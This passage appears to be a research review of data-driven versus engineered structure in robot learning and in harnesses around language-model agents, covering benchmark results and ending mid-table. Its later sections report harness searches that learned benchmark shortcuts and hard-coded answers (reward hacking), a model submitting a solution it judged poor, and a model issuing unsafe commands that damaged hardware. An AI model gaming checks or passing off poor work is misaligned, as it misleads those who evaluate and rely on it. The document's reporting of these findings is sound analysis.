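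Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, Aude Billard of the Swiss institute EPFL and Frank Park of Seoul National University defended the use of models. Billard argued that real-world data is scarce, simulation is limited and tasks vary endlessly, so scaling without structure could produce brittle robots. Park said that physics and biology supply principles of motion and force that data alone can't fully capture. Kaelbling was concerned about safety and warned that without models, "we risk systems that work, until they suddenly don't". Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech argued for a hybrid of models and learning from data, citing robots that had learned from raw data and struggled with unusual cases that a physical model could predict.

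As companies collect more data, Billard's point about scarcity gets weaker, but Kaelbling's weakens more slowly, if at all, because a robot that recovers from most of its mistakes, as Tedrake's did, can still fail without warning in a situation missing from its data.

Tedrake expected robotics to need both data and models. After the debate, a roboticist who used to favour planning and modular methods predicted in the blog post *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* that data would eventually win. The writer attributes much of this to cheaper equipment. A four-armed mobile kit for recording demonstrations now costs a little over $30,000, about the price of a single research arm when the writer was a student. The writer still expects robots to have modules, but expects them to be trained together and divided according to what data is available.

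### What more data has achieved

*Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics* (Sartor and Thompson, 2024) reviewed 327 papers and found that robots' performance improved along power laws as data, model size or computation grew, and that it improved faster than in language tasks. But only 13% of the papers varied scale, and all the results on computation came from one paper.

In the largest test since then, Generalist AI trained its GEN-0 models on the 270,000 hours described above. The company reports that the models' error in predicting a robot's next action also followed a power law, falling by the same factor each time the data doubled. Models with one billion parameters soon stopped benefiting from more data, while those with seven billion kept improving.

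On real robots too, models first trained on more data succeeded more often in blind comparisons, after further training on just 5.6 hours of data from the task. Success rates reached 99% in some cases, but only with the full dataset plus more than 550 hours of task-specific recordings.

Generalist AI's own curves suggest that robotics is still limited by data, since its model's error keeps falling as data grows, although the company concludes that robotics is "no longer limited by data". The company has shown that it can collect data much faster than Goldberg's estimate assumed. It didn't compare GEN-0 with an engineered system, so its results don't show where the crossover lies. It also found that the quality and diversity of the data mattered more than the amount.

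### When the objects move

A high benchmark score can hide how little a robot has learned. The most widely used test of VLAs is LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a bowl on a stove. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that its test tasks were the same as its training tasks, apart from tiny shifts in where the objects started. When the researchers moved the objects farther, the average score of π0.5, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, fell from about 97% to 21%. Two older models, OpenVLA and π0, fell from above 90% to about zero. The researchers also replaced an instruction to fetch the salad dressing with "xxx", and the robot still fetched it.

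Zhou and colleagues blamed rote memorisation, and Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave a more specific account in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*. In 381 runs with altered scenes or instructions, π0.5 carried out a familiar behaviour from its training 69% of the time and rarely moved aimlessly. In nine runs, the researchers swapped two objects and also shifted them slightly. Each time, the robot reached for the wrong object, the one now in the familiar place, but adjusted its reach to that object's exact position. It used vision to guide its movement but not to correct its choice of target.

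This happened because each instruction in the training data came with almost the same layout every time, so a model could succeed by learning one family of movements per instruction. More demonstrations of this kind didn't help much. As Chen and colleagues increased the data from a quarter of the original set to all of it, success with swapped objects or changed tasks stayed at least 34 percentage points below success on the standard tasks.

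Changing the training data helped much more. The researchers added mirrored or shifted versions of the scenes, in which the same instruction required a different movement, and trained on each original scene together with its altered version. Success with swapped objects rose from 36% to 59%, mostly because of the new data. On a real arm, they varied the layouts but kept the number of demonstrations at 400, and success at unfamiliar positions rose from 3 of 40 attempts to 35 of 40.

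These gains came from data and from people who understood what was missing. In one early attempt, the researchers mirrored scenes from front to back, which left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. As a result, the model couldn't determine the correct movement, and its success on the standard tasks fell from 94% to 24%. Brooks would count such choices about data as human design moved into the training set.

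The size of the drop depends on what changes. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) cites a success rate of 85.7% for π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus, a separate set of altered tasks. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) kept the original tasks and changed only the robot's setup, such as its camera positions. Models that had scored 93% to 98% fell to an average of 51% under the most severe changes. Newer models can still fail when objects are moved. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) reports that its model, PatchWAM, succeeded in 98.4% of standard trials but 8.8% of those with changed positions.

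### Giving the policy a list of objects

An engineered robot would normally locate the object before planning a movement to it, so moving the object would matter much less. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) builds this division into a small learned system. One part finds the objects and lists their positions, and another uses the list, the camera images and the instruction to choose movements. With 210 million parameters, the system averaged 72% across all the changes in LIBERO-PRO, compared with 53% for π0.5, a model more than ten times its size.

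Singh and Kanjilal also checked whether the policy used the list. When they shuffled the positions in the list but left the images correct, success on one group of tasks fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. Nearly tripling the size of the part that chooses movements raised the overall score by only one point, which suggests its size was not the main limit on performance.

The comparison doesn't show how much the list helped on its own, because Singh and Kanjilal also trained their system on more than 130,000 rearranged demonstrations. The object finder learned from labels that the simulator supplied automatically, but in a real kitchen somebody would have to produce those labels.

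### Adding a planner

Long tasks pose a different problem because the robot must remember what it has already done. *τ0-VLA* (Cai, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy on 40,115 hours of real-world data and tested it on household jobs with and without a planner above it. The planner keeps a written record of progress and gives the policy one step at a time, such as picking up the egg. Without the planner, the policy receives only the instruction for the whole job.

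| Task | Policy alone | With planner |
|---|---|---|
| Clean a room | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Prepare ingredients | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Cook tomato and egg | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Make milk tea | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| All tasks | 27.5% | 45.0% |

More than half of the gain came from the cooking task, where salt was the main difficulty. Salt barely changes how the food looks, so a policy working from the current image tended to add it again or leave it out, whereas the planner could check its record. The planner made no difference on the milk tea task, where the robot chose the right steps but fumbled the lid or the straw. The total gain was only seven successes in 40 trials, so luck may have played a part.

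This structure is compatible with Sutton's argument. People chose to separate planning from movement and labelled the steps in the training data, but the planner is a neural network, and the same design served all four tasks. The separation also let the researchers use search. When the planner predicted the results of several possible steps before choosing one, successes rose from 16 to 23 in 30 trials across three tasks, although the accuracy of its choices levelled off as computation increased.

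A planner has to be well designed to be worth adding. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) compared many versions and found that a careful combination beat both a VLA alone and a VLA with a simple planner. Structure can matter most when data is scarce. *Triplet2Track* (2026) reports that a system that plans in terms of objects and their relations averaged 74.8% success in a low-data test. The best of the other systems tested, which included a version of π0.5 fine-tuned for the tests, averaged 30.4%.

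### Data or design?

*What Matters* (2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, concludes that diverse data contributes most to success in familiar conditions, while the model and its training objective matter most when conditions change. Chen and colleagues' results complicate the second conclusion, since most of their improvement with swapped objects came from better-chosen data. The survey also warns that many benchmarks can't separate the two influences, because they test robots under the same conditions used in training.

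To test Goldberg's claim about timing, researchers would need to run an engineered system and a VLA on the same job while increasing the data for both. None of these studies did this, although the structured systems did well with little data and GEN-0 improved with a great deal of it. Package sorting would suit such a test because companies already have years of recordings and customers who count dropped packages.

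## Robot programs written by language models: how much the supplied functions matter

A language model can control a robot by writing a program that calls functions people have supplied. Researchers can measure the value of this hand-built structure by removing functions. Several groups ran such tests in 2026, on models that improved greatly during the year.

### How a program controls a robot

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of ways for a language model to direct a robot. At one extreme, the model picks one skill at a time from a fixed menu. At the other, it writes a program that makes the choices as it runs. For example, Code as Policies, a 2023 system, wrote Python programs that located objects, worked out the geometry and moved the arm. People can read, correct and rerun such programs.

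Roboticists call the supplied functions primitives. A high-level primitive does a whole job, such as picking up an object, and a low-level one does a single step. With high-level primitives, a program to lift a red cube might need only two lines:

```
grasp = find_grasp("red cube")
pick_up(grasp)
```

With low-level primitives, the model has to write something closer to this:

```
image, depth = read_cameras()
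mask = sam3_text_prompt(image, "red cube")
points = to_robot_frame(mask, depth)
grasp = choose_grasp(points)
move_joints(solve_ik(above(grasp)))
move_joints(solve_ik(grasp))
close_gripper()
move_joints(solve_ik(above(grasp)))
```

The example is simplified, but `sam3_text_prompt` and `solve_ik` are among the low-level functions that Fu, Yu and colleagues gave language models in *CaP-X* (2026). The first uses a neural network to outline the cube in the image, and the second calculates the joint angles that put the gripper in a given position (inverse kinematics). The model would also have to write helper functions such as `to_robot_frame`.

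Small errors in these steps can make the robot miss. Suppose the cube appears 100 pixels to the right of the image's centre, the camera's focal length is 500 pixels, and the cube is 0.80 metres away. The cube is then 100 × 0.80 / 500 = 0.16 metres to the right of the camera's line of sight. If the program uses a distance of 0.90 metres instead, it will place the cube 2 cm too far to the right and 10 cm too far away, and the gripper will miss it.

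### Removing the high-level functions

Fu and colleagues, whose project Goldberg co-led, tested 12 models on seven simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes, wiping up a spill and passing an object between two arms. In the easiest setting, the models had high-level functions and exact object positions from the simulator. The researchers then made the models rely on cameras, replaced the high-level functions with low-level ones, and finally removed the examples of how to use the low-level functions. They ran 100 trials of each task in each setting.

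Average success fell at every step. Some of the low-level programs crashed, but this explained only part of the drop. The low-level functions initially came with usage examples that the high-level ones lacked, so the high-level functions may have helped more than the comparison shows.

No model matched human experts in the hardest setting. Seven of the researchers, each with at least two years of robot programming experience, wrote programs using the same functions and averaged 88.5% success. But they could test and debug their programs, while each model had to write its program in one attempt.

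High-level functions also limit what a program can do. With low-level functions, some models wrote programs that tried a second way of finding an object when the first failed. A program that relies on a fixed function for finding objects can't do this. Fu and colleagues therefore suggest judging models as general-purpose robot programmers mainly by how well they use low-level functions, because success with high-level functions may reflect the work of the people who wrote those functions.

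### Letting the model try again

Fu and colleagues next let the models see the results of their programs and write more code. The scene did not reset between attempts, so a cube the robot had knocked over stayed where it was. Error messages and printed values helped most models. Adding camera images led to worse results than using text alone, but it helped to have a separate model describe in words what had changed in the scene.

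With this feedback and low-level functions, Gemini 3 Pro did better than it had with high-level functions and only one attempt. It could also match the results it got with high-level functions and the same feedback. Extra computation during the task therefore made up for the missing functions, which supports Sutton's argument, although the researchers report this comparison for only one model.

They then built a system that also ran several copies of a model in parallel and combined their programs. It had a library of nine functions that Gemini 3 Pro had distilled from the models' earlier successful programs. On four of the seven tasks, the system matched or beat the experts' programs, which got only one attempt.

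The system did much worse on LIBERO-PRO, the altered household tasks on which VLAs lose most of their success. Its success rate averaged about 20% when objects changed places, compared with 25% for the VLA π0.5. When the instruction named a different object, the system averaged 16%, compared with less than 1% for π0.5. A program can look for whichever object the instruction names, but the robot must still grasp that object to complete the task.

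### Stronger models and three levels of support

By September, one model seemed to need much less help. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RLE-BENCH*, tested 11 models on robot engineering, including five simulated kitchen tasks such as opening a fridge and turning on a burner. Each model worked on these tasks with three levels of support:

- basic controls, camera images, optional depth measurements and readings of the robot's own position
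- the same, plus ready-made movements, tools for 3D geometry, and networks that outline objects and suggest grasps
- all of this, plus exact object positions from the simulator

A model had up to eight hours to practise and write code, then five trials in unfamiliar kitchens. Its score was its success rate, reduced by up to a fifth if it used many practice steps. For example, a model that succeeded in four of the five trials after using half of its 50,000 steps scored 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or 72 out of 100.

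GPT-6 Astra averaged 80.5 over the three levels, Claude Fable 5.1 47.5, Claude Opus 5 40.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 34.4. None of the other seven models averaged above 11. More support generally raised scores and lowered costs for most models, including the GPT-5.6 and Opus models and Gemini 3.7 Flash. GPT-6 Astra did well with the basic controls, gained little from the extra support, and sometimes did worse with it. Ma and colleagues suggest that outside modules may interfere with a strong model's own perception and reasoning.

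The evidence for interference is weak, because each score comes from one run with five trials, and a single failure can lower the score by up to 20 points. GPT-6 Astra also had little room to improve. A score cannot exceed the success rate, so the model must have succeeded in at least 80% of its trials on average. The results are stronger evidence that the model could do well without the extra functions than that the functions hurt its performance.

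### Fixed templates for programs

Designers can also restrict how a model organises its program. For example, they can require the model to write an ordered list of rules, such as "if the gripper is holding the cube, move to the bowl" followed by "otherwise, go to the cube". The robot repeatedly carries out the first rule whose condition is true.

*Toward Agentic Robotics* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Google, compared five such templates with ordinary Python. The comparison was part of a project with more than 470,000 simulated trials on eight benchmarks. The table shows how the templates affected first-draft programs by three models, listed from weakest to strongest.

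| Model | Average change in success, in percentage points | Significant gains | Significant losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +7.6 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −5.9 | 3 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −3.0 | 1 | 5 |

Templates helped the weakest model and, on average, hurt the other two. Opus lost less than Sonnet despite being the stronger model, so the harm doesn't simply grow with model strength. Nearly all of Opus's loss came from the LIBERO-PRO tests that changed the task, where templates lowered its success by 18 points on average. In the other comparisons, which covered most of the tasks, they raised it by about one point.

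### Choosing gripper positions directly

A harder test gives the language model no ready-made skills, so it must choose each position and angle of the gripper. Lai and colleagues found that all three models did this badly. The table shows the percentage of successful trials on three two-armed tasks from the RoboDojo benchmark, and on LIBERO-PRO tests with moved objects or a changed task.

| Test and method | Flash | Sonnet | Opus |
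|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo: model chooses gripper positions | 0.7 | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| RoboDojo: model calls π0.5 | 44.7 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| LIBERO-PRO: program with perception and motion functions | 10.6 | 33.8 | 56.9 |
| LIBERO-PRO: the same program functions plus π0.5 | 36.2 | 39.4 | 48.4 |

Without a language model, π0.5 scored 50.7% on the RoboDojo tasks and 28.4% on the LIBERO-PRO tasks. It therefore performed better on its own on tasks it had been suitably trained for. When the tasks changed, Opus did best with a program that measured where objects were and moved the gripper there.

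Giving Opus the VLA as well lowered its success rate by 8.4 points, so the extra function was a hindrance by the test used for other structures. But after Opus learned from its failures on practice trials, revising its programs over eight rounds with both kinds of function available, it succeeded in 96.2% of the same LIBERO-PRO tests. It had presumably learned when to call the VLA.

GPT-6 Astra, which Lai and colleagues left out of their test of direct control, was much better at it. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in 22.5% of trials across RoboDojo without any learned motor policy or scripted skills. That was about three percentage points more than the best public robot policy, but the model did worse than that policy on tasks that required precision, memory or many steps.

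Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *JustRUA*, suspected that the harness caused much of this weakness. They tested one change at a time on 111 trials covering all 42 RoboDojo tasks, with partial credit for progress. The original harness scored 29.7. Keeping every earlier image in the model's context and stopping each movement after about 0.8 seconds, so the model could look again, raised the score to 38.0.

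Named skills made almost no difference. With the full image history but without the shorter movements, the system scored 34.6 using named skills and 34.7 using gripper positions. The version that scored 38.0 dropped to 37.0 when given a library of operations that the system wrote for itself. Information about the scene's geometry was more useful. The score reached 50.3 after Wang and colleagues added readings from the grippers, estimates of depth, and code for calculating 3D coordinates from pixels. In the last step they also removed the limit of 100 decisions per trial, so the coordinate code may not account for all of the final gain.

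Direct control also works to some extent on real robots. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) had nine models choose gripper positions for a two-armed robot on six tasks, with at most 40 actions per trial. The best models averaged 45% to 48% of the available credit, though they rarely finished a whole task. Record scores doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. That trend can't last long, because a score of 48% can double only once before reaching 100%.

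Stronger models coped better with faults such as a sagging arm. In bowl stacking, for example, the gripper's sensor gave the same reading whether the gripper held a bowl by its thin wall or held nothing. The stronger models checked by trying to lift the bowl. Weaker ones often misread the sensor and wasted actions regrasping a bowl they already held.

### What the studies can't show together

The three main studies measured different things, and none of the models in CaP-X appeared in the other two. Their results therefore don't establish a trend from models needing the functions in March, to one no longer needing them in September, to templates being a burden by November. Showing a trend across models would require testing old and new ones on the same tasks with the same functions.

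The studies also differed in which functions they counted as basic rather than advanced. Fu and colleagues counted the network that outlines objects as basic, so every model in CaP-X had it. Ma and colleagues withheld it at their lowest level of support, so GPT-6 Astra managed with fewer supplied functions than any model in CaP-X, but it also had hours to practise and write its own.

Evidence about the strongest models covers only a few models. Only GPT-6 Astra managed without the extra support in RLE-Bench, and Lai and colleagues didn't include that model in their comparison of templates. All three main studies relied mostly or entirely on simulation. The comparison within Wang and colleagues' study is more informative about named skills because they kept the model and tasks the same.

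### Can models write the functions themselves?

*Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict Wang and colleagues. With some human guidance, an AI programming agent wrote tools for whole movements, such as picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. On five RoboDojo tasks, GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 52% with these tools, compared with 16% when it chose fingertip positions directly. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 60% with the tools, compared with 32% without them.

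Most of this gain came from two tasks, swapping blocks and pouring balls. The tools for swapping blocks included a procedure for putting a block on a pad, and the agent wrote a special tool for pouring. On the other three tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 5 of 15 trials with the tools and 4 without them, while Opus succeeded in 8 either way. Functions designed around a task therefore still helped the strongest models, but general ones made little difference to their success.

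The tools cut GPT-6 Astra's average trial from 13.8 minutes to 9.4, because the model no longer had to think about every movement. GPT-6 Astra and Opus succeeded in 56% of trials when they could choose what to do next after each tool finished, but in only 24% when they wrote a whole program in advance with the same tools.

In another part of RLE-Bench, Ma and colleagues asked models to write functions and a manual for a new agent facing an unfamiliar kitchen task. Agents using GPT-6 Astra's functions and manual earned 86.2% of the available credit. People who still want high-level functions, for speed or to help a weaker model, may therefore not have to write them themselves.

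### Which functions are still needed?

The best models can now do without many high-level functions and program templates, but they still benefit from accurate information about where objects are. RLE-Bench provided depth measurements even at its lowest level of support. In Wang and colleagues' study, depth was one of the most useful additions, reducing the number of times the gripper closed on nothing from 41 to 16 across 42 trials.

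*Robo-Harness K1* (2026) tested perception tools by removing one group at a time from a system that used a Gemini model. Removing any one group lowered success on LIBERO-PRO from 70% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the group. Each setting had only 30 trials, so it is uncertain which groups matter most.

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, argue that the accuracy of the supplied functions limits what a program can achieve, however well the model combines them. Lai and colleagues' results partly support this. When they replaced measured depth with estimates from a single image, the success rate of programs that used only motion functions fell by about 30 points. For programs that also called a VLA, it fell by about 10, because the VLA worked from camera images and could correct small errors as the robot moved. A learned policy is therefore still useful for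 delicate contact and when depth measurements are poor.

Wang and colleagues' system did well even though its depth estimates could be wrong by tens of centimetres. It moved in short steps and looked again after each one, which probably let it correct mistakes that a fixed program would have carried through to the end. Better feedback can raise Gao and colleagues' ceiling, but it costs more. The final version of Wang and colleagues' system cost at least $12.53 per trial, compared with $4.94 before they added geometric information.

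None of these studies removed inverse kinematics or an equivalent low-level controller. Even when a model chooses gripper positions directly, conventional software turns them into joint movements. This conversion is exact geometry that works for any task the arm can perform, so a model would gain little by learning it.

Leet and colleagues also kept checks that stopped the arms from exceeding their operating limits or moving too far in one action. They report that the tests on real arms in *An Unexpected Robot Policy* were stopped after 33 recorded trials because GPT-6 Astra repeatedly gave unsafe commands and damaged the hardware.

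## Software around language-model agents: does its value fall as models improve?

The strongest models can now control a robot without many of the functions that people used to write for them. Language models that repair software or look things up online also depend on hand-built software around them, called a harness, and researchers have compared many harnesses on these tasks. If Sutton is right, an elaborate harness should matter less as models improve. That is true on some tasks, but on some harder ones the better models gained the most from an elaborate harness.

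### A minimal harness and an elaborate one

mini-SWE-agent, a common baseline in these comparisons, is little more than a loop with a command line. It sends the model a task, the model replies with a command, and the harness runs the command and adds the output to the conversation. This repeats until the model submits its work. To fix a bug in how a program reads dates, a model might search the code for the relevant function, open the file, edit it and run the tests. The model chooses these steps, and nothing in the harness requires them.

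Products such as Claude Code and OpenCode add to the loop. They can include separate tools for finding, reading and editing files, and a to-do list for long jobs. They may also let the model hand part of the job to a subagent, another copy of the model with a fresh conversation and its own instructions. When the conversation gets too long, the harness may shorten or summarise the older parts.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of a harness into six parts: what the model observes, what stays in its context, the control loop, the available actions, stored state, and checks on the results. Some parts mainly guide how the model works, as a to-do list does, while others give it something it lacks, such as files that outlast the conversation.

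A better model should need less advice. If it already runs the tests after every edit, a harness that makes it do so adds nothing and may hinder it when the tests are irrelevant.

### Repairing bugs

The clearest evidence for this prediction comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, with tests that check each fix. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses leaderboard results for the same models in different harnesses to calculate each harness's lead over mini-SWE-agent. The last column below gives this lead as a share of the bugs that mini-SWE-agent failed to fix.

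| Harness | Model | Lead, in percentage points | Lead as a share of mini-SWE-agent's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.6 | 29% |
| OpenHands | Claude 4 Sonnet | 5.5 | 16% |
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.6 | 20% |
| SWE-agent | Claude 4 Sonnet | 4.1 | 12% |
| "Tools" | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.4 | 22% |
| "Tools" | Claude 4 Sonnet | 7.5 | 21% |
| "Tools" | Claude 4 Opus | 5.6 | 17% |

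Every harness had a smaller lead over mini-SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet than with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, partly because there were fewer failures left to remove. mini-SWE-agent fixed 52.8% of the bugs with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 64.9% with Claude 4 Sonnet. That improvement explains nearly all of the decline in the lead of the harness listed as "Tools". OpenHands and SWE-agent also removed a much smaller share of the remaining failures with Claude 4 Sonnet, so their leads shrank by more than the improvement alone would explain.

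Hu and colleagues then ran their own comparison on 300 bugs from a newer set, SWE-bench Pro. They tested five Qwen and five DeepSeek models with mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. Among the Qwen models, OpenCode's lead fell from about 6 percentage points (about 18 bugs) with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 (8 bugs) with Qwen3.7-Max.

The DeepSeek models followed a different pattern. OpenCode barely helped the weakest, R1, but helped V3 and V3.1 more. With V4-Pro, the strongest, OpenCode fixed 34.3% of the bugs and mini-SWE-agent fixed 33.7%, a difference of two bugs. The researchers suggest that a very weak model can't make use of a complex harness, while a strong one can fix many of the same bugs without it.

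They also point out that bug repair follows a fairly fixed routine, and that developers may have trained recent models specifically for it. If so, part of the routine has moved from the harness into training, much as knowledge of walking moved from robots' controllers into rewards and simulated terrain.

In February 2026, METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found no clear benefit from commercial harnesses. It measures an agent's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the agent completes about half the time. METR compared Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with its own general-purpose harnesses, and resampled the results to estimate how often each would have the longer time horizon. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat a simple loop in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's Triframe harness in 14.5%.

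The GPT-5 comparison is poor evidence for simple harnesses, because Triframe is more elaborate than Codex. Before every action, Triframe has one copy of the model suggest a strategy, several more propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Codex is mostly a simple loop with longer instructions. METR found that the companies' tuning of harnesses for their own models made no clear difference on its tasks.

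Those products are also designed for a person to check in on the work, but METR's tests had no such person. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. In one run with Claude Code, Opus 4.5 completed its four-step plan, found that the solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

### Writing whole programs

Hu and colleagues found nearly the opposite on a harder task. In ProgramBench, an agent can run a working program and must write a new one that behaves the same way, which can take tens of thousands of lines of code. On a sample of 70 tasks, only the newest models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did consistently better with OpenCode than with mini-SWE-agent. The pattern was similar on GitTaskBench, where agents must work out how to use existing code to do a job.

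The researchers ran all 200 ProgramBench tasks with these two models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 45.1 with mini-SWE-agent, 52.5 with OpenCode and 52.8 with Claude Code. OpenCode's advantage over mini-SWE-agent was 7.4 points, compared with less than one point for the same model on bug repair.

The minimal harness, mini-SWE-agent, let the models explore badly. Some ran many experiments on the original program without covering its main functions. In one task, an agent using mini-SWE-agent ran 133 experiments on jq, a tool for processing data, and its version passed 25% of the tests. With a harness that the researchers built from separate components, it ran 43 experiments and passed 68%. In another task, the agent using mini-SWE-agent tried a calendar program only three times before it started writing its own version. With the other harness, it tried the program 45 times, and the share of tests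 passed rose from 62% to 75%.

Two choices in the study may have favoured the elaborate harnesses. To save money, Hu and colleagues allowed 300 steps per program instead of the benchmark's usual 1,000, which penalises agents that waste steps. They also turned off the models' extended reasoning, so a harness may have supplied planning that the models would have done themselves with reasoning on.

### General-assistant tasks

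Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested the prediction that the most capable models would depend least on their harness. Starace registered this prediction before collecting data. GAIA is a set of questions that require searching the web, reading files and combining the results.

The study compared three harnesses. The first was a basic loop. The second had a planner to divide the task, an actor to carry out the parts, and a rater to review progress. The third had the model write a complete plan before using any tools, then carry it out. Each of five models attempted every question three times with each harness.

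The table shows the gap in accuracy between each model's best and worst harness, in percentage points. A fault in Anthropic's API stopped many of the Claude runs, so whether the software's value appears to fall as models improve depends on how one treats those runs.

| Model | Easier questions, faulty runs removed | Harder questions, faulty runs removed | Harder questions, faulty runs counted as wrong |
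|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

On the easier questions, the gap in accuracy between the basic loop and the planner, actor and rater shrank steadily from Haiku to Opus, as predicted. But on the harder questions, Opus had the largest gap, scoring 56% with the basic loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. GPT-5.5, also a leading model at the time, had the smallest gap, so capability alone doesn't explain the pattern.

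The 28-point figure is also less certain than it looks, because the basic loop had different tools from the other two harnesses. It had a web browser where they had a search tool, and it lacked their text editor. The two structured harnesses shared the same tools, and in Starace's statistical model, they have nearly the same advantage over the basic loop for Opus. Their planning or their tools could explain that advantage.

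Starace completed 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs, and half of the 30 combinations of model, harness and difficulty were missing some runs. The interface fault occurred when a model fetched a web page. If the fault was more common on difficult questions, removing the faulty runs would make the structured harnesses look better than they were. Starace had also planned to let the models reason at length but turned this off because of the cost. The study is therefore good evidence that harnesses can matter a great deal to a strong model, but weaker evidence that they matter more to stronger models.

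### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games with no stated rules or goal, so an agent has to explore, remember what it finds and plan. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, but only with a "provider adapter", a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% with the standard harness, according to the ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

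The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had shown a similar gap in September, scoring 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness does provide some memory, by letting a model carry forward notes it selects. EconoTimes (2026) reports that the two runs also differed in reasoning effort, which was set to maximum with the standard harness and high with the adapter.

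More effort would normally help, so the difference in settings probably doesn't explain the adapter's advantage. The adapter itself is the likelier cause, but two overall scores can't show which part of it mattered. They also don't show whether a minimal harness is better than an elaborate one, because a minimal harness that suits a particular model could outperform an elaborate one that doesn't.

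Constantin (2026) credits the software in the title *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, but the same model had to solve the games in both setups. The higher score shows what the model could do with software that suited it. Between September and November, the gap between the scores with the adapted and standard harnesses fell from 37 points to 30. The score with the adapted harness could not rise further, so any improvement with the standard harness had to narrow the gap.

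### Harnesses that AI systems write

People no longer have to write a harness by hand. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta-Harness, a system that gives an AI agent the code, scores and full run records of earlier harnesses. The agent writes new versions, the system tests them on a set of practice tasks, and the cycle repeats. At the end, the system keeps the version with the highest score. The model that does the tasks stays the same throughout.

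*HarnessX* (2026), from the Darwin Agent Team, divides this work into stages that summarise the records, plan a change, write it and criticise it. The team tested three models on five benchmarks and improved 14 of the 15 combinations, by an average of 14.5 points overall. The largest gain was on ALFWorld, a household game played through text, where the success rate of the small model Qwen3.5-9B rose from 53% to 97%.

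The Darwin Agent Team concludes that weaker models benefit most, which would support the prediction, but this conclusion depends heavily on one benchmark, ALFWorld. The average gain across all five benchmarks was 18.7 points for Qwen, 14.3 for GPT-5.4 and 10.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without ALFWorld, the averages are 12.4, 12.7 and 10.5. The team also measured the gains on the same tasks that guided the search and generally reported the best round, so gains on new tasks would probably be smaller.

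Ding and colleagues show that such gains can be misleading. In one of their own runs of Meta-Harness on ALFWorld, the harness for a very small model grew from 66 lines of code to 503. The new code listed the likely locations of 47 kinds of object and contained fixed recipes for heating, cooling and cleaning them. The expanded harness completed every practice task without calling the model. During the search, a language model had written the kind of program that Sutton warns against writing by hand.

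The researchers divide the gain from a search into three parts:

- **Extra computation:** the original harness's score when it gets as much computation as the new one, minus its usual score.
- **Shortcuts:** the new harness's score, minus its score after the researchers disable code that exploits quirks of the benchmark.
- **Remainder:** the new harness's score without the shortcuts, minus the original harness's score with the extra computation.

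In one test on 35 multiple-choice mathematics questions, a search raised the number of correct answers by 18. Shortcuts accounted for 14 of these and extra computation for 2, leaving 2 that neither explains. The main shortcut was to choose the option stating that one of the other options was correct but that a stronger result could be proved. This option appeared in 21 questions and was right every time. All three search systems in the study learned to choose it.

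Across the 21 tests with a statistically significant gain, shortcuts accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. At most about a third came from anything else, because the researchers may have missed some shortcuts. Shortcuts and extra computation explained less of the gain on SWE-bench Verified, but two of the four harnesses that Meta-Harness wrote for it did worse than the originals on unseen bugs. Another search system found no improvement on that benchmark for Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest model in the study.

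Automated search is a general method, but a larger search on a flawed benchmark may simply find more of the flaws.

### Training a harness into a model

In *Harness-Zero*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed a specialised harness after using it to train a model. They first had an AI agent develop a specialised harness for each of three kinds of task. They then ran a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, in a minimal harness with only a command line. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, checked each action the small model proposed against the guidance in the specialised harness, and replaced any that conflicted with it with one the small model could have taken itself. They trained the small model on the corrected records, then removed both the specialised harness and GPT-5.6 Sol's supervision.

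The table shows the percentage of tasks completed at each stage.

| Task | Minimal harness | Specialised harness | Minimal harness, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
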